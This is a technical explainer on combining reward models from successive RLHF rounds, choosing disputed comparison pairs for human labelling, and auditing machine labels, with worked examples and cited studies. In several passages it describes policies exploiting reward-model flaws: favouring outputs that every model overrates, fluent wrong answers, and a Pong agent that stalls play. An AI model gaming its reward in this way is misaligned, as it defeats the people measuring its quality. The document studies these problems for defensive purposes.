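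Reward models from different rounds don't necessarily make a more usefully diverse ensemble than reward models trained with different seeds. Developers usually start every round's reward model from the same base model, so the ensemble lacks the variety in base models that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. If every round also replays the original human comparisons, the members can all learn the same labelling mistakes. If each round continues training the previous reward model, the members resemble checkpoints from one long run. Ramé and colleagues averaged such checkpoints and got lower accuracy, because the early ones were inaccurate and the late ones were too similar. Changing the data each round would add some variety, but the early members would still be the least accurate on new outputs.

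Giving each ensemble member a different base model doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewards a model for solutions that evaluator language models give a high probability of "Yes". One experiment averaged the log-probabilities from four evaluators: the model in training and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward rose more smoothly than with one evaluator, but after an initial improvement, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell while the average reward kept rising. These evaluators had no reward-model training, so a trained ensemble might do better. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested weight averaging and found that the combined reward model still preferred biased answers and that reinforcement learning made the policy more biased.

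### Putting scores on one scale

Suppose the round-1 model scores output A at 0.2 and output B at 0.9, while the round-4 model scores them at 3 and 2. The raw mean is 1.6 for A and 1.45 for B, so A ranks higher. But suppose scores for the same prompt typically have a spread of 1 under the round-1 model and 5 under the round-4 model. Dividing each score by its model's spread gives A scores of 0.2 and 0.6, and B scores of 0.9 and 0.4. The mean is now 0.4 for A and 0.65 for B, so B ranks higher.

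The minimum and the penalised mean also depend on the zero point. The table shows three combinations for the same example, with $\rho = 0.5$. The last row adds 5 to both round-1 scores, which does not change that model's predicted preferences.

| Scores used | Mean, A and B | Minimum, A and B | Penalised mean, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 1.60 and 1.45 | 0.20 and 0.90 | 0.62 and 1.30 |
| Divided by spread | 0.40 and 0.65 | 0.20 and 0.40 | 0.38 and 0.62 |
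| Raw, with 5 added in round 1 | 4.10 and 3.95 | 3.00 and 2.00 | 3.50 and 2.05 |

The added constant leaves the difference between the means at 0.15 but reverses the ranking by the other two methods. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that such arbitrary constants make the minimum of raw scores meaningless. They add the term $\eta\,(r(x,y_c) + r(x,y_r))^2$ to the loss, with $\eta = 0.01$, to pull the two scores in each training pair toward opposite sides of zero.

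That works when all members train on the same pairs. When they train in different rounds, each model's zero is the score of an average answer from its own round's policy, and the policy's answers change between rounds. Suppose a typical round-4 answer is 2 points better than a typical round-1 answer. The round-1 model will score the round-4 answer at about 2 and the round-4 model will score it at about 0, so the minimum will nearly always be the round-4 score. The team would think the round-1 model was limiting drift when it almost never affected the reward. Subtracting each model's average score on a common set of answers to the same prompt corrects this.

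Dividing by the spread isn't always right either. In the Bradley–Terry model, a raw margin corresponds to a predicted probability that people prefer one response over the other. The round-1 model predicts that 67% of people would choose B, and the round-4 model predicts that 73% would choose A. If both predictions are well calibrated, the raw mean correctly favours A. Dividing by the spread assumes that the round-4 model's wider spread carries no information. That assumption is reasonable after rounds of hard self-labels, which can widen margins without making them more accurate, but it is wrong if the model has learned from human labels to tell current outputs apart.

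The team can decide between A and B by fitting a scale factor for each model to held-out human comparisons, as it could for a frozen reference. If the round-1 factor is 1, B wins as before when the round-4 factor is 0.2, but A wins when it is above 0.7. The held-out pairs should include recent outputs, because a factor fitted only to old pairs would overstate how trustworthy the round-1 model is on new ones.

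### Results over four rounds

Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles would help when developers periodically retrain the reward model on fresh labels. Wolf and colleagues tested this in the same four-round simulation they used to compare ways of keeping old data. They compared using only the latest reward model with using the mean, the minimum or the weight average of the reward models from all rounds so far.

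With reward models of 70 million parameters, neither the mean nor the weight average clearly beat the latest model alone. All the methods gave similar gold scores until the policy had moved about 50 nats, and the mean and the weight average differed noticeably only at intermediate distances. Training one reward model on the comparisons from all four rounds still worked best. Wolf and colleagues conclude that developers may as well choose among the combinations by how much compute they need, which favours the latest model or a weight average.

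With 160 million parameters, the mean and worst-case optimisation improved more than the other methods, and by round four they came close to the results of concatenating the data. Wolf and colleagues suggest that combining reward models works only when the individual models have enough capacity. They may be right, but the evidence comes from comparing only two model sizes, both very small.

Each round's reward model began with a new, random scoring layer, which may have made the combinations less effective. The formulas use raw scores, and the models' zero points could differ. Weight averaging may have suffered too. Ramé and colleagues first trained a scoring layer on its own and then started every member with it, because a random one can distort the network's representations early in training.

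The gold model labelled every round, as in the replay experiments, so the results suggest only that old reward models add little when every round has good labels. They don't show whether a round-one reward model trained on human labels can protect against machine labels in later rounds, which is the main reason to keep it in an ensemble.

### When an old reward model helps

Averaging an old reward model with the latest one can make the reward less accurate, even if the old model has no systematic bias. Suppose the two models' errors on current outputs are independent, with a variance of 1 for the latest model and $V$ for the old one. The error of their mean then has a variance of $(1+V)/4$, which is below 1 only if $V$ is below 3. At $V = 9$ the variance is 2.5, so the mean is much noisier than the latest model alone. Giving the old model a weight of 10% instead of 50% would lower the variance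 to 0.9, slightly below the latest model's.

Adding the September version to an ensemble of the reward models for Meta's chat characters would have helped little, because its accuracy on later chats was close to chance. The December version had been trained on the same human comparisons and showed no sign of forgetting them, so the older version would not have restored anything the newer one had lost.

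An old reward model is more useful when later rounds use machine labels and the policy still writes the kinds of answers that people compared in the first round. An equal-weight mean gradually dilutes its contribution. Suppose people prefer B, and the round-1 model favours B by 1 point, but every later model favours A by 0.5. The mean favours B by 0.25 in round two, is tied in round three, and favours A by about 0.13 in round four. Fixing the round-1 model's weight at one half prevents this, but is much the same as keeping a frozen reference and averaging the later models.

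When scores are on a common scale, taking the minimum keeps an old model's low score from being diluted, even if that score is outdated. Suppose the round-1 model scores a fluent wrong answer about the Electoral College at 1 and the correct answer at −1. People then check the figures, and the reward models from rounds two to four all score the wrong answer at 0 and the correct one at 2. The mean is 1.25 for the correct answer and 0.25 for the wrong one. The minimum is −1 for the correct answer and 0 for the wrong one, so the wrong answer ranks higher because of one outdated model, although the three later models have learned the correction. The penalised mean ranks the correct answer higher at $\rho = 0.5$ but the wrong one higher at $\rho = 1$. If the scores were the same but the round-1 model was right and the later models had learned from faulty machine labels, the minimum would have given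 the better result.

Worst-case optimisation also gets stricter with every round. Suppose four models score familiar answers with a typical error of 0.2 points and a new kind of answer with a typical error of 1 point. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of the four scores is on average 0.2 points too low for familiar answers and 1.0 too low for new ones. A new kind of answer therefore has to be about 0.8 points better to earn the same reward. With ten models, it has to be about 1.2 points better. This caution is useful if most unfamiliar answers exploit flaws in the reward, but it slows the policy's improvement if most of them are better answers.

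A team with some recent human comparisons can estimate how much each round's model should count. If $m_i$ is the margin that model $i$ gives to A over B, the team fits coefficients $a_i$ in

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i m_i\Big)$$

and trains the policy on $\sum_i a_i r_i(x,y)$. Fitting to margins removes arbitrary zero points, and the coefficients adjust for scale and accuracy together. A coefficient near zero means that a model adds nothing to the others on the pairs in the sample. Four coefficients need far fewer labels than a new reward model does. But a low coefficient may undervalue an old model whose main use is to reject rare, high-scoring answers that the sample missed.

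## Reserving human labels for cases of disagreement

Because human labels are scarce, a team can reserve them for the pairs its reward models disagree on and have machines label the rest. Each round then includes new human judgements of the policy's current outputs, which replay, regularisation, frozen references and ensembles don't provide. The main weakness is that a pair never reaches a person if every model makes the same mistake about it.

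### One round of selection

A round has six steps:

1. The policy writes several outputs for each prompt, and the team forms candidate pairs from them.
2. Several models each predict how likely a person is to prefer one output to the other.
3. The team calculates how much the predictions for each pair differ and sorts the pairs by the result.
4. People label the most disputed pairs until the budget runs out.
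5. A machine labels the remaining pairs.
6. The team retrains the reward model on both kinds of label and keeps the human ones for replay in later rounds.

If model $i$ gives A a margin of $m_i$ over B, it predicts that a share $p_i = \sigma(m_i)$ of people would choose A. The usual measure of disagreement among $k$ models is the variance of these predictions around their average $\bar p$:

$$V = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(p_i - \bar p)^2$$

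Suppose four models predict 90%, 80%, 30% and 20%. The average is 55% and the variance is 0.0925. If all four predict 55%, the average is the same but the variance is 0. In that case, every model predicts that people are almost evenly split, and one more label would add little information.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* that the variance of raw scores also reflects arbitrary constants, which cancel out in the margin between two scores.

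*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) counts votes instead. If a share $p$ of the models ranks A first, the disagreement is $p(1-p)$, which peaks at 0.25 when the models split evenly. This measure leaves out confidence, so two models that give A probabilities of 51% and 49% get the same disagreement score as two at 99% and 1%.

The same paper considers information gain, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If two models predict 40% and 60% for one pair, and 80% and 100% for another, the variance is 0.01 for both pairs, but the information gain is 0.020 nats for the 40–60 pair and 0.075 for the 80–100 pair. Both models treat a person's answer on the 40–60 pair as close to a coin toss, so that answer is weaker evidence of which model is right.

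A team can also create disputed pairs deliberately. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) trains one model to maximize disagreement in the ensemble by writing the alternative that a response is compared with. A second model learns to avoid responses on which the ensemble is easy to exploit.

### What a disagreement can reveal

Reward models trained on the same comparisons with different seeds disagree on pairs whose ranking those comparisons don't determine. Human labels on these pairs fill gaps in the data, so a team can learn more from each label by using such an ensemble to choose which pairs to label. The ensemble is poor at detecting drift, because models trained on the same faulty machine labels will probably make the same errors and therefore agree.

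Disagreement between an old reward model and its successor shows what retraining changed, so it is better for finding drift. Labelling only the pairs on which they disagree also reduces the number of labels needed. In the earlier example of a reward model retrained on its own labels, the two versions disagreed on 10% of pairs, and the old one was right on 54.5% of those. A team needs about 470 labelled disagreements to distinguish that rate from 50%, and would have to label about 4,700 random pairs to get that many. The other 90% of pairs can't affect the comparison, because on those pairs both versions are right or both are wrong.

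A reward model trained on an AI judge's labels disagrees mainly with the labels that don't fit the pattern of the rest. Sending these disagreements to humans therefore catches the judge's occasional mistakes. But if the judge consistently favours fluent wrong answers, like the one about the Electoral College, the reward model learns the same preference, so the two agree and no human label is requested.

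A single model can also flag pairs that are unlike its training data. Xu and colleagues train a model that reads both answers and outputs one margin, then measure how far its internal representation of a new pair is from those of the training pairs. They use this distance because it reflects uncertainty that more data could reduce, whereas no label can settle a question on which people are evenly split. On RewardBench and RM-Bench, accuracy fell as the distance grew. Sending the uncertain pairs to a slower AI judge improved accuracy more than sending it the same number of random pairs. A team could use the same rule to choose pairs for people to label, which would add new human judgement that the AI judge's labels don't contain.

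### Mixed results in robots and games

Early work on learning from human comparisons already used disagreement between models to choose which pairs people would compare. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players by asking people to compare video clips one or two seconds long. They usually trained three reward models, each on a random resample of the comparisons. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they could show to people and kept the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most.

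On some tasks, requesting labels for the pairs the models disagreed on worked worse than choosing pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues call the method a crude approximation and say that a better rule would estimate how valuable each label would be. The comparison used synthetic labels that always matched the task's true reward, so human error can't explain the failures. The small ensemble may be part of the reason. When three models vote, the variance can only be 0 or 0.22, so the method can't rank the disputed pairs.

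The timing of the labels also matters. In another test, the team collected every label at the start of training. On the game Pong, the player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the same volley went on indefinitely.

*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) reports better results in robot control, where selecting by disagreement produced the best policies more reliably than the other selection rules from an earlier comparison. For language models, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports that its algorithms, including a simple rule based on uncertainty, consistently beat existing methods. The tests covered reward model accuracy and the ability to choose the best of several answers.

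### Google DeepMind's test with language models

Earlier work on language models reported that choosing informative comparisons reduced the number of labels by a factor of two to five. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report a factor of more than ten. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy with up to 200,000 prompts and one comparison per prompt. A reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained on real human feedback, replaced human labellers. It converted its scores for two answers into a Bradley–Terry probability and sampled its choice from that probability, so it sometimes chose the answer it scored lower.

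For each prompt, the policy generates 16 answers, which make 120 possible pairs. The reward model has 100 small networks, called heads, on top of one shared network. Each head predicts the preference for every pair, and the pair whose predictions have the greatest variance across heads goes to the simulated labeller. After each batch of 64 choices, the method updates the reward model, the heads and the policy.

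The heads disagree because each contains a small random network that is never trained. A second network in each head learns to fit the choices despite the random offset this adds. The trained network can cancel the offset where there are many similar comparisons, so the heads agree there, but the offsets remain where there are few. The heads add less than 5% to the number of parameters.

One prompt was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", and a choice between those would give the reward model useful information.

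The experiment compared four methods:

| Method | Answers come from | Reward model training | Pair sent for labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy | Once, on all choices | Random |
| Periodic | Policy from the last period | From the first checkpoint, on all choices so far | Random |
| Online | Current policy | Small update after each batch | Random two of 16 |
| Information-directed | Current policy | Small update after each batch, with 100 heads | Most disputed of 16 |

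The information-directed method used fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline training on 200,000. This reduction comes from combining the selection of disputed pairs with online updates and a small constant added to each training signal. The constant is meant to prevent a collapse that Asghari and colleagues saw in earlier online algorithms. In online training, choosing disputed pairs brought a large gain over choosing random ones.

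The paper also projects a 1,000-fold saving, with a million choices matching a billion offline, by extrapolating from curves fitted to the win rates. For the saving to grow from the measured tenfold to 1,000-fold, each tenfold increase in choices would have to match about a 150-fold increase in offline choices. The offline curve would also have to hold for 5,000 times as many choices as the experiment used.

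The periodic method resembles Bai and colleagues' procedure. Every 400 batches, or 25,600 choices, it restarts the reward model and the policy from their first checkpoints and retrains them on everything gathered so far. Shorter periods give better policies but require more computation, which the online method avoids by making small updates. But the online reward model takes one step on each batch of choices without replaying it, so the model has less protection against forgetting. The win rates measure only the policy, so they wouldn't directly show whether the reward model had become worse at judging older outputs.

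These results measure label efficiency and don't test resistance to drift from machine labels. The simulated human labelled a pair for every prompt, and no conflicting machine labels entered the training data. The simulated human also judged the final policies, so a policy that learned its biases would have scored higher. The heads share one main network, so a bias in that network would probably appear in all 100 predictions without raising their variance. Asghari and colleagues list modelling uncertainty deeper in the network as future work.

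### Dividing labels between people and AI judges

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use a reward model to find an AI judge's mistakes. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels. The method then sorts the pairs by margin, which is the reward model's score for GPT-4o's choice minus its score for the other response. It automatically reverses the labels with the most negative margins and sends the next most doubtful pairs to people. The next reward model trains on several copies of each human label and on the machine labels with the largest margins.

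Human labels on 6% of the HH-RLHF comparisons raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. On summaries of Reddit posts, labels on 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Labelling the same number of random pairs helped only slightly. Xu and colleagues concentrated the labels on a quarter of each dataset, so people labelled about a quarter of the pairs in that part.

An ablation shows how much depends on what happens to the labels afterwards. The table gives accuracy in per cent after five rounds.

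| Training | HH-RLHF | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Starting reward model | 75.0 | 74.7 |
| No human labels | 75.7 | 75.2 |
| Human labels, not repeated, with doubtful machine labels kept | 75.8 | 76.0 |
| Full method | 87.7 | 83.7 |

Human labels made almost no difference until the team repeated them four times and dropped doubtful machine labels. This fits how replay works, since a small share of human labels can't outweigh a large share of machine labels that contradict them.

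The accuracies on HH-RLHF are surprisingly high, given that Bai and colleagues' final reward model reached only 67% to 74% on the helpfulness comparisons they collected for the same project. The labels in the RLTHF test may therefore have been more consistent than ordinary human choices, in which case 6% might not be enough in practice. Reversing labels automatically is also risky in later rounds, because a drifting reward model could reverse a correct label that contradicts its bias.

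In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) look directly for the reward model's errors. They collected 40 million public preference pairs and worked through about a million of them in eight rounds. In each round, they trained a reward model on AI labels and tested it on human-verified ones. For every pair the model got wrong, they retrieved eight similar pairs from the unverified pool. For pairs it got right, they retrieved fewer the more confident the model was, for example four at 60% confidence and one at 90%. AI judges then labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples.

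This search starts from human labels, so it can find a mistake that the reward model and the AI judge share, provided the mistake also occurs among the human-verified pairs. Checking only the cases where the two models disagree would miss such a mistake.

People did not help label the remaining tens of millions of pairs. The team kept a pair's existing label without another check if the reward model agreed with it, even with 51% confidence. AI judges decided the labels for the other pairs. A separate filter kept only labels that matched a reward model trained solely on human-verified pairs and also matched either the AI judges or the main reward model. The filters can still miss errors that these models share.

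The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model in the comparison averaged 73.8. When Liu and colleagues tested a single round, filtering the data with AI labels alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Including human-labelled examples in the AI judges' prompts improved on AI labels alone by 0.9 points, which extended some of the benefit of human judgement to pairs no one had checked.

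### Human confirmations in EvoHIL

In some systems, people supply only positive labels. *EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains robot arms to do tasks such as inserting a USB plug. A classifier gives a reward when it detects success in camera images, but its accuracy can fall when the lighting changes. During training, a human operator confirms some of the successes, and each confirmed image becomes a positive example. Every other image is a provisional, or "weak", negative, even if the classifier detected success in it, so the classifier can't turn its own predictions into positive labels.

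EvoHIL also penalises the classifier for moving away from a frozen original. It accepts a new version only if balanced accuracy, the average of the classifier's accuracies on positives and negatives, exceeds 92% on held-out labels. It then moves the deployed weights only a tenth of the way toward the new ones.

On a candy-pushing task, the updated classifier's agreement with the operator's labels was about 96% after two scene changes, while the original classifier's agreement fell to about 46%. On a longer task, putting away a medicine box, the figures were 91% and 40%. These figures come from single runs, and the labels used to measure agreement were not held out from training. Robot performance is more independent evidence. Under altered lighting, the complete system succeeded in 93% of candy trials and 73% of medicine-box trials, compared with 70% and 47% without the updating classifier.

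A missing confirmation doesn't prove failure. Suppose the robot succeeds in 60% of attempts in bright light and 80% in dim light, but the operator confirms 90% of the bright successes and 45% of the dim ones. The confirmation rates are then 54% and 36%, so the classifier would wrongly learn that success is more likely in bright light. If the classifier detects a success before the operator confirms it, that success also becomes a negative example. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this bias and describe the classifier as matching the operator's confirmations, which may differ from actual success.

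### Errors that no model disputes

Suppose the models agree on 90% of pairs and are wrong on 5% of those. Then 4.5% of all pairs, or 4,500 in a round of 100,000, are mislabeled but never sent to people for review. If machine labels would be wrong on 40% of the disputed pairs, having people label all of those would correct errors on 4% of all pairs, leaving more than half of the original errors in place.

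Policy training can make these errors more common, because the policy learns to write outputs that all the models overrate. For example, if Eisenstein and colleagues had used disagreement within their ensemble to choose which outputs people labelled, people would probably have seen few of the lists that all its members favoured.

A team can estimate the hidden error rate by having people label a random sample of the agreed pairs. With 400 pairs and a true error rate of 5%, the 95% margin of error is about 2 percentage points. Reducing it to 1 point takes about 1,800 pairs. RLTHF includes a similar check, but it covers less than 0.1% of the data and samples only the pairs with the highest margins, where errors are least likely. That check can detect a judge that gets the task badly wrong, but it can't estimate the error rate among all agreed pairs.

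Audit labels have to be more reliable than ordinary ones. Suppose an annotator disagrees with the majority view on 15% of pairs, whether or not the machine label is right. If 5% of the machine labels are wrong, the annotator will contradict the machine on 18.5% of audited pairs. The team can correct for this if it knows the 15% figure, but the corrected estimate from 400 pairs will have a margin of error of more than 5 percentage points. Collecting several labels per pair or having annotators check facts would work better.

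An audit of 400 pairs would find only about 20 of the 4,500 errors. It would also have a 13% chance of completely missing a fault that affects 0.5% of agreed pairs. The errors it does find are useful because the team can search for similar pairs, as Liu and colleagues did, and send those to people too.

### Weighting a selected sample

The pairs that people label are unusually difficult, so accuracy on them is a poor estimate of accuracy overall. Suppose a round has 1,000 disputed and 9,000 agreed pairs. People label 600 of the disputed pairs and 400 of the agreed ones, both chosen at random, and find machine errors in 40% and 5% respectively. That makes 260 errors in 1,000 labels, or 26%. To correct this, the team weights each label by one divided by the pair's chance of selection. Disputed labels then count 1.67 times and agreed labels 22.5 times:

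$$\frac{240 \times 1.67 + 20 \times 22.5}{10{,}000} \approx 8.5\%$$

These are importance weights, but the team sets the selection probabilities itself instead of computing them from two policies. The weights can't correct for the missing agreed pairs if people label only the most disputed ones.

*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) describes a suitable way to select pairs when comparing language models. The method gives each possible comparison a probability of receiving a human label, subject to a total budget, then makes an independent random draw for each. A team retraining a reward model could give disputed pairs a high probability and agreed pairs a low one. The team should store the probability with each label, since it will need these probabilities if it later uses the labels as a test set.

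The choice of which pairs humans label also affects training. If every pair stays in the training set, with human labels on the disputed 10% and machine labels on the rest, the mix of outputs doesn't change. Training on the human labels alone would leave out the undisputed pairs. Including each human-labeled pair four times, as RLTHF does, raises the share of disputed pairs from 10% to about 31%. This may be necessary for the human labels to outweigh the machine labels, but it makes the reward model fit difficult cases better and common ones somewhat worse.

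### Noisy labels on hard pairs

Models often disagree on a pair because the two outputs are almost equally good, which makes the choice hard for people too. If 55% of people prefer A, a single label matches the majority preference 55% of the time, and a majority vote of five labels matches it only 59% of the time. If 80% prefer A, using five labels instead of one raises the figure from 80% to 94%. Extra labels therefore help much more on pairs where people have a clear preference that the models haven't learned.

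The team can't know in advance which disputed pairs will also divide human labelers. It could collect two or three labels per pair and ask for more only if those labels lean one way. For an even split, a soft label of 50% keeps the reward model from learning a strong preference that people don't have.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for errors by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted preference becomes $0.9\,\sigma(m) + 0.05$, so one contradictory label adds at most 3.0 to the loss, however large the margin. Without this change, a contradictory label on a pair with a margin of 6 would add about 6.0. But the assumed error rate is the same for every pair, and people make more mistakes on hard ones. The 2024 work on robot control has a similar limitation, because its error-prone simulated labeller mislabels a random 10% of the selected pairs.

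Annotators can label hard pairs more reliably when they have guidance and research tools. When Liu and colleagues' annotators saw only the conversation and two answers, their labels raised the reward model's average benchmark score from 71.0 to 71.4. That gain could be noise, since models trained on the different subsets of data varied by up to 0.6 points. Adding notes on the task and on what a good answer should contain raised the score to 72.1. The full protocol, in which annotators could also use search engines and AI assistants but made the final decision themselves, raised it to 74.2. The protocol requires a web search for any task that involves checking facts, so an annotator who followed it would probably catch the wrong figures in the Electoral College answer.
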